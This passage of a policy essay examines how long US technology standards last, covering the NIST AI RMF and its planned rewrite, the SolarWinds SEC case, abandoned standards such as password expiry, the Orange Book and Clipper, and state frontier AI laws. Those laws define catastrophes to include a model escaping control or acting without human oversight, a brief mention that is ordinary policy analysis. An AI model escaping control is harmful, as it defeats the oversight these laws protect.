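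Mappings between the AI RMF and other standards make its content more durable than the document itself. They let a company satisfy more customers with one set of records, which gives it more reason to keep doing the work. They also make the framework easier to replace. If NIST withdrew the AI RMF, a customer could ask for ISO/IEC 42001 instead, and a supplier that had already mapped one to the other would lose little.

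Dhiman warns that the common mappings are incomplete and in places misleading, because they present documents with different purposes as near substitutes. The AI RMF is a guide to managing risk over a system's life, ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's management, and the European Union's AI Act regulates particular systems according to their intended use, so a company could have an excellent management system and still sell a recruitment tool that breaks European law.

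### How courts and regulators use frameworks

A framework can matter in court even if no statute or contract mentions it. In a negligence case, judges and juries have to consider what a careful company would have done, and both sides can cite a well-known framework as evidence. A plaintiff's expert may say that the defendant ignored a cheap precaution that NIST had recommended for years. The defendant's expert may say that the company followed the framework and was unlucky.

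American courts treat common practice in an industry as evidence of reasonable care, but it is not conclusive, and they can find that a whole industry has been careless. The classic example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), in which a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for barges lost in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, and the court found the owners liable even though most other tug owners did not supply them either. State safe harbours such as Ohio's, by contrast, can defeat a claim outright.

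Revoking an order has little effect on a framework's use as evidence in court. Courts ask what a careful company would have done at the time of the harm, so even a version that NIST has since withdrawn can be good evidence about conduct from when it was current. Its value falls as technology changes. If an AI company relied in 2028 on a document written in 2024, the plaintiff's expert might undermine that defense by pointing to the document's age.

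Regulators that enforce general duties use frameworks in a similar way. The Federal Trade Commission, which brings cases against companies whose data security is unreasonable, told businesses in 2016 that the Cybersecurity Framework was consistent with its own approach. It added that the framework is not a checklist and that there was really no such thing as complying with it. A company can use the framework to explain its decisions to the commission but cannot expect immunity for doing so.

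### The case against SolarWinds

A company can also create liability for itself by claiming to follow a framework. The Security Statement on SolarWinds' website said that the company "follows the NIST Cybersecurity Framework", according to the National Law Review. Russian hackers had used SolarWinds' software updates to reach its customers. On 30 October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, sued SolarWinds and its chief information security officer, Timothy Brown. The SEC alleged that they had misled investors about the company's security.

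Some of the evidence against SolarWinds came from the company itself. It had used the framework to score its own security from 0 to 5 in five areas, and for several years it gave itself a 0 or a 1 in some of them, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2024). The framework has no pass mark, so an outsider would have struggled to prove that SolarWinds did not follow it, but the low scores made the company's claim to follow it much easier to attack.

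Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but allowed the fraud claims about the Security Statement to continue. Downes, Friedlander and Prager (2024), in *Court Dismisses Most of SEC’s Claims Against SolarWinds*, explain that he analysed only what the statement said about passwords and network access. The SEC alleged that SolarWinds gave employees administrative access almost indiscriminately and that the password to one of its servers, "solarwinds123", had been publicly available. Engelmayer let the claim about the NIST framework also proceed. At that stage he was deciding only whether the SEC's allegations, if true, would be enough to support its claims.

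The judge rejected the argument that the Security Statement could not mislead investors because the company had written it for customers. But he dismissed the claims about press releases, blog posts and podcasts because SolarWinds had praised its security there in terms too general for a reasonable investor to rely on. It is therefore legally safer for a company to make vague claims about its commitment to security than to describe what it does. "We follow the NIST framework" falls between the two, since it names a specific document, but that document does not require specific measures.

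Engelmayer also rejected the SEC's claim, brought under a 1934 law, that weak cybersecurity was a failure of "internal accounting controls". He held that the provision concerned financial accounting and warned that the SEC's reading would let the agency regulate even the padlocks on storage sheds. The remaining fraud claims concerned SolarWinds's statements about its security, so a company that had made no such statements would not have faced them.

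On 20 November 2025 the SEC dropped the case. The SEC's *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025) says the dismissal is with prejudice, which prevents the agency from bringing the same claims again. The SEC said it was exercising its discretion and that the decision did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. No court decided whether the statement about NIST was false, and neither SolarWinds nor Brown paid a penalty in the case.

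The SEC started its case against SolarWinds under a chair chosen by Biden and ended it under one chosen by Trump, so this kind of enforcement can change with an election, much as an executive order can. Private lawsuits are less exposed to elections. SolarWinds agreed in 2022 to pay $26 million to settle a separate suit by its shareholders, and a later change at the SEC could not affect that settlement.

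The case may discourage honest self-assessment. Low scores in an internal report can become evidence, so a cautious lawyer might advise a company to score itself generously or not at all. It would be better for companies to keep their scores honest and make narrower public claims. SolarWinds would have found it much easier to defend a claim such as "We assess ourselves against the framework every year."

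### What is known about adoption

ISO can count its certificates because an accredited body issues each one. There is no similar record of who uses NIST's frameworks. An organisation can use part of the Cybersecurity Framework without telling anyone, or mention it on a website without applying it.

In the best-known estimate, the research firm Gartner put the share of American organisations using the Cybersecurity Framework at 30% in 2015 and predicted that it would reach 50% by 2020. NIST repeated both figures, but an organisation could count as a user without changing much.

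The federal government has had trouble producing better data on adoption. In February 2022 GAO, Congress's audit agency, examined the 16 sectors that the government classes as critical infrastructure, each of which has a lead federal agency. Eight years after NIST published the framework, the agencies for three sectors had determined how widely organisations had adopted it, those for four had taken first steps, and those for nine had not begun. GAO had found in 2018 that organisations lacked the money and skilled staff to adopt the framework, and that some had other rules to follow or more urgent priorities.

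Even a reliable count of users would not show whether they had become more secure. A company may name a framework in a contract and produce the accompanying documents without changing its decisions, and most customers see only the name and the documents. In the installed-base rule, such a company can therefore get all of n·v, and only d depends on the framework working. If customers rarely look further, a standard can keep its users for years while doing little good.

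Simons and Broniatowski (2026) examined this gap for the AI RMF in *Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt*. They had a language model, GPT-5.5, play four roles at a lender: a top executive, a business-line executive, a middle manager and the person responsible for the AI system. Each role dealt with three problems, such as an apparent disparity in lending to a protected group. In half of the runs the lender used a conventional model to score loan applicants, and in the other half an AI assistant helped staff assess them. Five runs of each combination gave 120 responses, which a language model then scored.

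All 120 responses turned the framework into sensible tasks for the role. Only 57 received full marks for improving how the organisation governed its AI, for example by getting a warning to someone with the power to act on it. Only 22 also described a plausible way to reduce the risk. Responses for the top executive got full marks for governance in all 30 runs, but those for the person responsible for the system did so in just three, although that person would be among the first to notice a problem. Seventeen of the 60 responses about the scoring model described plausible risk reduction, compared with five of the 60 about the AI assistant. The scoring model had thresholds and error rates that people could monitor, whereas much of the assistant's risk came from how staff relied on it.

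Simons and Broniatowski simulated staff rather than observing real companies, so these numbers are not adoption rates. The scoring method explains part of the gap between roles, since a response needed a link to someone with authority and executives already had it. As Simons and Broniatowski acknowledge, the simulated staff were probably better informed about their organisation than real staff would be. This makes the low scores for risk reduction more worrying. They recommend that NIST's guidance connect each activity to the decision it should improve and to a person who can make that decision. A customer could similarly use a questionnaire to ask a supplier when its risk process last led it to delay, restrict or withdraw an AI system.

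## Standards that were rewritten, left to age or abandoned

Most of the standards described so far are still in use, which makes them a biased sample. A standard that nobody follows produces no certificates and few court cases, so people forget it. Anyone who looks only at the survivors will overestimate how long standards last. Standards also fail in different ways. A government can have the text rewritten, a newer standard can take over, or buyers can ignore the standard from the start. Auditors can also go on enforcing advice that its publisher has dropped.

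### The rewrite of the AI RMF

The AI RMF is the main current example of a standard that a government wants rewritten for political reasons. In the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), the Trump administration told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI), and climate change, citing free speech. The plan argues that AI will affect how people learn, work and follow the news, so developers should build it with freedom of expression in mind. The administration also wanted the AI the government buys to reflect truth "rather than social engineering agendas".

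This concern is partly reasonable. Companies in every state use the framework, and some laws reward them for it, which is a reason to keep contested political goals out of it. But the plan did not identify a passage that had led any developer to suppress speech. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the AI RMF does not specifically mention misinformation or disinformation. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *America’s AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing* (2025) objects more broadly that the United States had little red tape to remove compared with the European Union or even China. That objection applies well to the AI RMF because the framework is voluntary, so deleting a passage from it does not by itself free a company from any duty.

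How much the rewrite changes depends on how literally NIST reads the instruction.

| Subject to remove | Related text in AI RMF 1.0 | Literal reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | No specific mention | Nothing to delete | Could extend to the Generative AI Profile, which covers false information |
| DEI | Govern 3, on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | Reword one category | Could also weaken passages on fairness and harmful bias |
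| Climate change | Mentions of the environment, the planet and sustainability | Little or nothing to delete | Could remove the advice to assess the environmental impact of training models |

The DEI passage is the easiest to find. In Govern 3, one of the framework's 19 categories, NIST asks organisations to give priority to "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility processes" when they map, measure and manage AI risks. Only one of the category's two subcategories concerns the make-up of the team. In the other, NIST asks organisations to define who is responsible for overseeing an AI system, and it could keep that subcategory under a new heading.

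A broad reading would do more damage. In the executive summary, NIST warns that AI systems without proper controls can amplify "inequitable or undesirable outcomes", and it also asks organisations to test for bias. A lender that stopped testing its model for bias would be less likely to notice that it was rejecting good customers. The 2020 statute constrains NIST by requiring common definitions of fairness and bias, but it does not say how much testing the framework should recommend.

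The plan's instruction also seems to omit the most obvious target, the Generative AI Profile, since it names only the AI RMF. The profile has a risk category called "information integrity", which covers misinformation and disinformation, and another on environmental impacts. If NIST also revises the profile, the open reference in Texas's HB 149 would bring the new wording into state law.

NIST has been slow to carry out the instruction. In slides from 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) still listed the revised framework under "Looking Ahead".

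NIST's main page for the framework, *AI Risk Management Framework*, still offers the 2023 text for download. No public draft of the new version is known as of early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan came out. Companies can keep using version 1.0, but those setting up a risk programme today have to guess which parts will change.

A second rewrite, Trump's change from "artificial intelligence" to "super intelligence", has moved faster, though Dickey explains that existing regulations, contracts and historical documents can stay as they are. NIST kept the AI RMF's name in the menu of its retitled topic page. Its new publications use the new term, and some have new numbers. NIST's November draft report on attacks is SP 2400-102, whereas the previous edition was NIST AI 100-2. A contract that cites the old number may not cover the new edition unless it also mentions successors.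 California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence", Giella reports, so companies there will have to deal with both terms.

### Regular password changes

Advice to change passwords regularly shows the opposite problem, because people kept following it after NIST had abandoned it. In 1985 the National Bureau of Standards, as NIST was then called, told federal agencies that a password should last no more than a year. The Defense Department gave the same limit that year in its *Password Management Guideline*, along with a formula for the chance that an attacker guesses a password during its lifetime:

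P = L × R / S

L is how long the password lasts, R is how many guesses the attacker can make per unit of time, and S is the number of possible passwords. A password of six random letters has 26^6, or about 309 million, possibilities. An attacker who makes ten guesses a minute for a year tries about 5.3 million, so P is 1.7%. If the password lasts only 90 days, P falls to 0.42%.

The chance of guessing at least one of the user's passwords over the year is still about 1.7%. Each password is only a quarter as likely to be guessed, but the user will have about four of them, and the attacker can keep guessing. Adding two letters would help far more, since it multiplies the number of possible passwords by 676. If an attacker steals the file of scrambled passwords and can test ten billion guesses a second, a six-letter password lasts about 0.03 seconds, so changing it every month instead of every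 year makes no difference.

Regular changes could still help by locking out someone who has already stolen a password. Zhang, Monrose and Reiter tested this in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010), using more than 7,700 old accounts at the University of North Carolina. They wrote a program that predicted a user's next password from an earlier one, for example by adding one to a number at the end. For 17% of the accounts, it found the next password in fewer than five guesses. Given a copy of the scrambled passwords, it could work out 41% of the new ones within about three seconds each.

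NIST reversed its advice on passwords in June 2017. SP 800-63B, part of its revised guidelines on digital identity, said that organisations should not require regular password changes, and should require a change only when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. It also advised against requiring particular kinds of characters. In 2025 NIST turned the advice against regular changes into a prohibition for organisations that claim to follow the guidelines.

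Many organisations took years to respond to NIST's reversal. Microsoft removed password expiry from its recommended Windows settings in 2019. The White House budget office gave federal agencies until January 2023, five and a half years after the reversal, to stop requiring regular password changes and special characters. The payment card standard required a password change every 90 days until its 2022 version gave companies an alternative, and the older version stayed valid until March 2024.

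The best figures come from Germany, where the Federal Office for Information Security dropped the rule from its guidelines for companies in 2020. Gerlitz, Häring and colleagues, in *Evolution of Password Expiry in Companies* (2023), surveyed companies three times after the change. In the last survey, three years on, 45% of the 80 respondents said their company still made people change passwords regularly. Some thought it improved security, and others said they had to satisfy someone who still required it. The researchers recruited people through the office's newsletter, so the respondents were probably better informed than most, and the share among all German companies may well have been higher.

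The related advice on special characters also spread slowly. *Password policies of most top websites fail to follow best practices* (Lee, Sjöberg and Narayanan, 2022) found that 54 of 120 popular websites still required particular types of character.

An organisation has little reason to be the first to drop a rule like this. Following it takes each employee a few minutes and causes some irritation, which no manager has to account for, while a manager who drops it may get the blame for the next break-in. A number such as 90 days is also easy for an auditor to check, and a requirement that is easy to enforce is more likely to stay in force after the evidence for it has gone.

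Dated references add to the delay. Revision 2 of SP 800-171, which defence contracts still name, requires contractors to enforce "a minimum password complexity" and a change of characters in each new password. NIST carried this requirement over from the 2015 edition when it published Revision 2 in 2020, three years after it had moved away from such rules in its own identity guidelines.

### The Orange Book

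The Defense Department's first major standard for secure computers had far more official support than the AI RMF, but buyers still avoided it. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria*, known as the Orange Book for the colour of its cover, came out in 1983, and the department made it a formal standard in 1985. A centre at the National Security Agency (NSA) tested products against it and assigned each a class.

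| Class | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| D | None; for products that failed to reach a higher class |
| C1, C2 | Users control who can open their files; C2 adds individual logins and an audit record |
| B1, B2, B3 | The system labels information by sensitivity and enforces the limits itself, with a stricter design at each step |
| A1 | Much the same functions as B3, with mathematical methods used to verify the design |

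A 1987 national policy required federal agencies to have C2 protection within five years on shared computers that held classified or sensitive information, a goal known as "C2 by '92". Congress soon reduced the policy's reach with the Computer Security Act, signed in January 1988, which made NIST's predecessor responsible for standards for civilian agencies' unclassified systems.

The larger problem was that an evaluation could take years, and computer companies replaced their products faster than that. Microsoft released Windows NT 4.0 in 1996, and it received its C2 rating in late 1999, about three months before Windows 2000 went on sale. Windows NT 3.5 had earned the rating in 1995, but only for use on a computer without a network connection. An agency that insisted on an evaluated product would often have had to buy an old one and use it in a way that the evaluators had not tested. Many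 agencies bought the newer product instead.

The highest classes had an even smaller market. Digital Equipment Corporation spent most of the 1980s developing an A1 system for its VAX computers and had test versions running at customers' sites when it cancelled the project in 1990. It expected too few sales, partly because of export controls. The government had hoped its purchasing power would persuade companies to build highly secure systems, but it rarely bought enough of them to cover the cost. Steven Lipner, who led Digital's VAX project, later wrote a history of the standard, *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (2015).

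The criteria also suited the military better than anyone else. They focused on keeping secrets, whereas a bank worries at least as much about someone changing its records. In 1991, European governments published their own criteria, which separated what a product does from how thoroughly someone has checked it. A bank could then ask for careful testing without also having to buy military-style labels.

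The United States, Canada and several European countries merged their criteria into the Common Criteria, which was first published in 1996 and became the international standard ISO/IEC 15408 in 1999. It kept much of the Orange Book. The NSA rewrote the C2 and B1 requirements as "protection profiles", which each list the requirements for one type of product, so a supplier could still offer much the same protection under a new name. The Defense Department cancelled the Orange Book in 2002.

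The new system solved one problem with the old one. More than 30 countries came to recognise one another's certificates, so a supplier could spread the cost over a larger market. But some of the Orange Book's faults outlasted it, as its requirements did. In 2006 GAO found that agencies still had difficulty matching their needs with the evaluated products on offer.

### The Escrowed Encryption Standard

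The Escrowed Encryption Standard was meant to give people strong encryption for phone calls while letting the police listen in when they had legal authority. President Clinton supported it, but hardly anyone else did. His White House announced the idea in April 1993, and NIST published the standard in February 1994.

The NSA designed the system around a chip called Clipper. Each chip had its own secret key, which the government split into two halves. NIST held one half and the Treasury Department the other. When two people made an encrypted call, their devices agreed on a temporary key for that call. The chip encrypted a copy of the temporary key with its own secret key and sent the encrypted copy with the call. Police with the necessary authority could record the call, identify the chip, obtain both halves of its key and use them to recover the temporary key.

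Almost all of the roughly 300 public comments on the draft opposed it. Many people did not trust the government to hold the keys. The encryption method was secret, so outside experts could not properly examine it. Foreign customers had no reason to buy a phone that American officials could unlock, and buyers who wanted privacy could get encryption software without a government key, some of it free.

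Four months after publication, Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a way around the police access. The receiving chip used a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values, to check that the copy of the key was genuine. Blaze showed that a user could try random data until some of it passed the check, which took less than an hour on average. The two users could then have an encrypted call that the escrowed keys would not unlock. The flaw embarrassed the government but probably did not decide the outcome, since few people had wanted the product before he found it.

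Because the standard was voluntary, the government tried to create a market by buying devices itself. The Justice Department ordered several thousand AT&T phone devices with the chip, at more than $1,000 each, but private customers did not follow. The Defense Department made some use of the same encryption method in security cards, though the phone standard had little further use by the late 1990s.

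NIST nevertheless left the standard in force until October 2015, when it withdrew it with five other obsolete standards. It had stopped allowing agencies to encrypt new data with the method at the end of 2010. The standard was on the books for 21 years, longer than the Orange Book, but that figure overstates by nearly five years how long agencies could use it to encrypt new data.

### Staff, money and NIST's work since 2025

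Keeping a published document accurate takes people who know the subject, money to pay them and an office responsible for the work. NIST's *Information Security Handbook* went 20 years without a revision. NIST took comments on a new draft until 4 December 2026, and acknowledged that both the threats and its own guidelines had changed substantially since 2006. The revision was late because other work came first, not because of any controversy over the handbook.

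The National Vulnerability Database shows how quickly a service can deteriorate. When someone reports a software flaw, NIST adds a severity score and a list of affected products, which security tools use to warn customers. In February 2024 NIST sharply reduced this work. The security firm VulnCheck counted 12,720 new entries between 12 February and 20 May, and found that NIST had not analysed 11,885 of them (93%).

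NIST blamed the growing number of flaws and a change in support from other agencies. Congress had also cut NIST's budget for that year by about a tenth. NIST hired a contractor to help, but in April 2025 it stopped routinely updating entries from before 2018. No president had revoked anything, and the database remained online throughout. But companies that had to fix serious flaws by a deadline under a contract or the payment card rules still needed scores that NIST was no longer providing on time.

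NIST has also taken on a great deal of AI work since the revocation. According to its March 2026 slides, the AI Action Plan contains more than 90 actions, and more than 25 of them name the agency. Much of the resulting work extends documents that predate Biden's order.

| Work | Builds on | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber AI Profile | Cybersecurity Framework 2.0 and the AI RMF | Preliminary draft, with comments until 30 January 2026 |
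| Control overlays for AI | SP 800-53 | Draft outline, January 2026 |
| Profile on critical infrastructure | AI RMF | Concept note, 7 April 2026 |
| Guidance on AI incidents | NIST's guide to computer security incidents | Workshop report, 2 November 2026 |
| Revised AI RMF | AI RMF 1.0 | In progress, with no draft known |

The Cyber AI Profile covers protecting AI systems from attack, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. ExecutiveGov reported that NIST developed it from a concept paper in February 2025, a workshop in April and a series of meetings, and planned a fuller public draft for 2026. The National Law Review notes that many organisations lack dedicated resources for these risks, which is one reason they might welcome a ready-made guide. Crowell & Moring's alert *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* suggests that regulators,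 federal agencies and plaintiffs could treat the profile as a benchmark. That is plausible given how courts use other frameworks, but a preliminary draft is a weak basis for arguing that a company was careless.

The control overlays could matter more for contracts. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53 and adjusts them for a particular kind of system, so finished AI overlays would give buyers something closer to SP 800-171 than the AI RMF is. NIST planned to discuss them with users at a workshop in January 2026. The overlays would cover security, though, and not other risks, such as a well-secured model giving dangerous advice.

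The profile for critical infrastructure is at a much earlier stage. A concept note describes what it might contain, but operators of power grids or water systems cannot follow it yet. The incident work is also some way from finished guidance, although more than 400 people attended a workshop on it in May 2026. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists updating the agency's existing incident guide as future work. NIST has also continued to draft guidance on testing models, including *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November paper on how much AI helps people carry out difficult tasks.

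These projects show that the revocation did not end NIST's work on AI risk. They also compete for the same specialists. In the March slides, NIST asked its outside advisers how to recruit talented AI researchers faster, since they can usually earn far more at an AI company. The slides match nearly every project to a line in the Action Plan. This is a sensible way to defend a budget, but it also means a later president with a different plan could move the staff to other work without withdrawing any documents.

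### Why these standards failed and others lasted

Of these four cases, only the AI RMF rewrite resulted from a change of government, and NIST has not finished it. The Orange Book and the Escrowed Encryption Standard both had strong government support when buyers rejected them, and no politician was defending the 90-day password rule. Four selected cases cannot show how often each kind of failure happens, but they suggest that revocation is one danger among several, and perhaps not the most common.

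Demand from outside the government made the clearest difference. The code of practice that became ISO/IEC 27001 attracted companies even though no general mandate required them to use it. Clipper gave its buyers nothing they could not get elsewhere and added a risk they did not want. The Justice Department's phone purchases could not make up for that because they did not make the device more attractive to buyers such as banks.

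A standard also has to keep pace with the things it covers. The Orange Book required a small group of government evaluators to re-evaluate products that changed every year or two. The Pentagon's certification programme had a similar shortage of assessors in 2026, but its 110 underlying requirements survived because companies could apply them without waiting for anyone. Keeping pace is a serious difficulty for any AI standard that depends on outside testing, because developers update models more often than Microsoft updated Windows in the 1990s.

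A standard may last without upkeep, but it still needs a way for corrections to reach its users. The 90-day password rule needed no staff or budget once companies had put it into their settings and auditors had put it on their checklists, but it had no way to get the correction to them. The Cybersecurity Framework has done better, since NIST has revised it twice and laws such as Ohio's give companies a deadline for catching up. An open reference, which applies to each new version of a standard, would have ended the password rule much sooner if combined with a grace period, though it would spread a politically motivated rewrite just as efficiently.

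## What can last in AI safety policy

Three states have put Executive Order 14110's threshold for the most capable AI models, 10^26 computing operations, into their own laws. They copied the number instead of referring to the order, so the order's revocation did not affect those laws.

### The threshold of 10^26 operations

Training a model takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. A common approximation for the total is

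C ≈ 6 × N × D.

N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in its training text. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 33 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3.3 × 10^13) operations, or roughly 10^26. A developer can calculate this before training starts, which makes it practical to use in a law. Models trained with more computing power have also tended to be more capable, though the relationship is loose.

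California acted first, on 29 September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, and its wording for the threshold matches that of Biden's order.

New York's legislature had passed its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025 with a second test, whether the computing had cost more than $100 million (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*). Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026 (Wiley, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The amending bill (New York State Senate, 2026) uses California's definition, as does Illinois's SB 315 (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), which became law in July 2026. McDermott's *Illinois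 advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* traces the Illinois threshold to Biden's order.

The states changed some details. They count the computing used for later fine-tuning as well as for the original training run. They left out a lower threshold of 10^23 operations that Biden had set for models trained mainly on biological data. They reserve the heaviest duties for "large frontier developers", those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

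All three laws aim to prevent catastrophes, defined as single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. To count, the incident must involve a model that contributed by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping control. Biden's order singled out models that posed similar dangers, so the states kept more of the order than its numerical threshold.

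| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to publish a safety framework starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly independent audit | Not required | Not required | Required from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million for the first, then $3 million | $1 million for the first, then $3 million |
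| Yearly official recommendations for changes | From 2027 | From 2028 | From 2029 |

No publicly known model had crossed the threshold when Biden signed his order. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful had crossed it by the summer of 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those 200 will probably be unremarkable by 2030.

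The threshold can also miss dangerous models. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers and get much of the larger model's ability with far less computation. Training methods also keep getting more efficient, and a model gives better answers when it works longer on each question, without adding to its training total. California's legislators acknowledged part of this problem in the act's findings, where they wrote that smaller companies' models could pose catastrophic risks in the future and might need another law.

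For now, the computing threshold is better at identifying companies than models. Few leading developers could stay below both the computing and revenue thresholds, but a company's safety framework doesn't have to cover its smaller models, however capable they are. The European Union uses a lower computing threshold and lets officials designate smaller models that pose a systemic risk, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). This should cover more of the models that pose such a risk, but it leaves developers less certain about which rules will apply.

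### Company safety frameworks as binding texts

The main duty in all three laws is to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a frontier AI framework. Unlike NIST's frameworks, this is a company's own document describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must cover ten subjects, including the company's approach to "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

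That clause does not name NIST or any particular standard, and the laws don't set a minimum amount of a standard that a company must adopt. New York is slightly stricter because it requires companies to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject. A developer could probably comply by explaining which standards it uses and why it finds others unhelpful.

A standard becomes binding on a company when the company commits to it in its framework, even though neither the standards body nor the legislature imposed it. California's legislature, and later those of New York and Illinois, listed a developer's failure to comply with its own framework as a violation. Suppose a developer writes in its framework that it will follow a particular NIST document to test whether each new model could help someone make biological weapons. If it then releases a model without the test, the state's attorney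 general can sue for a penalty.

Such a commitment still binds the company if a president revokes an order or NIST withdraws the document. But the company can release itself by revising its framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The binding text therefore lasts as long as the company wants it to, or as long as it would find a public retreat embarrassing. Companies also have good reason to write vaguely, since a commitment to "appropriate testing" is much harder to breach than a commitment to a specific test.

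Illinois's audits could reduce this problem a little. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* identifies the law as the first in the United States to require large developers to have outside auditors check their compliance every year. The auditor must describe any material departures from the law's requirements and assess the company's internal controls. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, though it can't make payment depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. If a company's commitments are weak, the auditor can report that the company met them but can't require stronger ones.

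#### Why developers may keep their frameworks

CSIS compared six state bills with the EU's code of practice, commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. All of them call for developers to write a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and take measures to reduce them. A developer that has to write a framework for California, New York and the EU would gain little by dropping it if one of them repealed its law. ISO/IEC 27001 has the same advantage because it has many unconnected customers.

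The requirement also began as company practice. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, and Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the act as an attempt to let the state enforce those commitments. More demanding proposals did worse. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024, and CSIS notes that the newer state bills leave out that bill's requirement that developers be able to shut down a model. Legislators removed mandatory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before Illinois adopted its audits.

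The pattern suggests that a policy is more likely to last if companies already do most of what it requires. This also limits what the policy can achieve, because the companies that most need to change have had the least influence on existing practice.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, which has not become law, would go further in companies' favour. A developer would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly, provided it had published a safety protocol and met other conditions. This resembles Ohio's safe harbour for data breaches, but the harms could be far greater and the company would write its own standard.

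#### Links to federal guidance

California and New York let officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document as a substitute for their own rules on reporting incidents. The federal text must be at least substantially equivalent to the state's requirements. A developer that chooses to follow the federal text breaks state law if it then fails to comply with it. Federal guidance with no legal force of its own could therefore bind a company that chose it.

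If the federal government later weakened the text so that it no longer met the test, the state would have to revoke the designation. This avoids a weakness in Texas's AI law, under which any new version of NIST's profile counts automatically. Illinois would let a federal document replace its whole act, but only if the document also required independent audits. Officials may not have much to designate yet, because NIST's work on AI incidents has not gone beyond a workshop report.

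SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with the terms of an agreement between a developer and a federal body. An agency could perhaps use a secrecy clause to keep a developer from reporting certain incidents to California, without any vote in Congress. Federal preemption is the broader danger for all three laws.

### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

Testing depends on an organisation as well as a written standard. The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023, days after Biden signed his executive order on AI, to test advanced models and develop guidance on testing them. In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to new models before release. Congress had not established the institute by statute, so the next administration could have closed it.

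The Trump administration kept the US AI Safety Institute and in June 2025 renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CSIS reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI later made similar agreements with it. The number of developers taking part rose from two to five after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

The centre's priorities changed more than its agreements did. NIST's March 2026 slides list five priorities: spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Testing for dangerous capabilities can fit under the last two but is not listed.

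The centre has also had problems that no presidential revocation caused, including trouble keeping its leaders. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July, three months after his selection. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, and that its staff were reporting to the White House, which raised concerns about their independence.

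Some of the centre's work still reaches the public through a partner. In October the company Scale published DualChem, a benchmark meant to help government agencies judge the risks of using AI models in chemistry. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), which uses a newer abbreviation for the centre, calls it the partnership's first. A company's benchmark can outlast the government's interest as long as the company sees a benefit in maintaining it.

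In June the House Science Committee approved a bill from Jay Obernolte that would establish the centre in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The House had not voted on any of the committee-approved AI bills by mid-September. A statute would stop a Commerce secretary from abolishing the centre, but it could not by itself keep a director in the job or get the research published.

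#### NIST's other work on testing

NIST has kept producing testing guidance, although the draft on misuse risk stalled. In February 2026 it published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a guide to statistical methods for evaluations. That summer it released a draft on how organisations can design their own tests in four stages (American National Standards Institute, *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework*, 2026). An auditor in Illinois could use either document in 2028, even if NIST had stopped working on the subject by then.

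In July 2026 NIST also launched a voluntary testing service, the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE). NIST gives every participant the same data and scores every model with the same metrics, so developers can see how their models compare (NIST, 2026). It keeps the test data out of the models' training, because a model that has already seen the questions can score well without the ability being tested.

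The programme page for NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)* lists its first three tasks, which involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety. AITE does not test for catastrophic risk, but it could provide a useful model for safety tests, and its narrow technical tasks give politicians little reason to attack it.

### The 2026 order on testing before release

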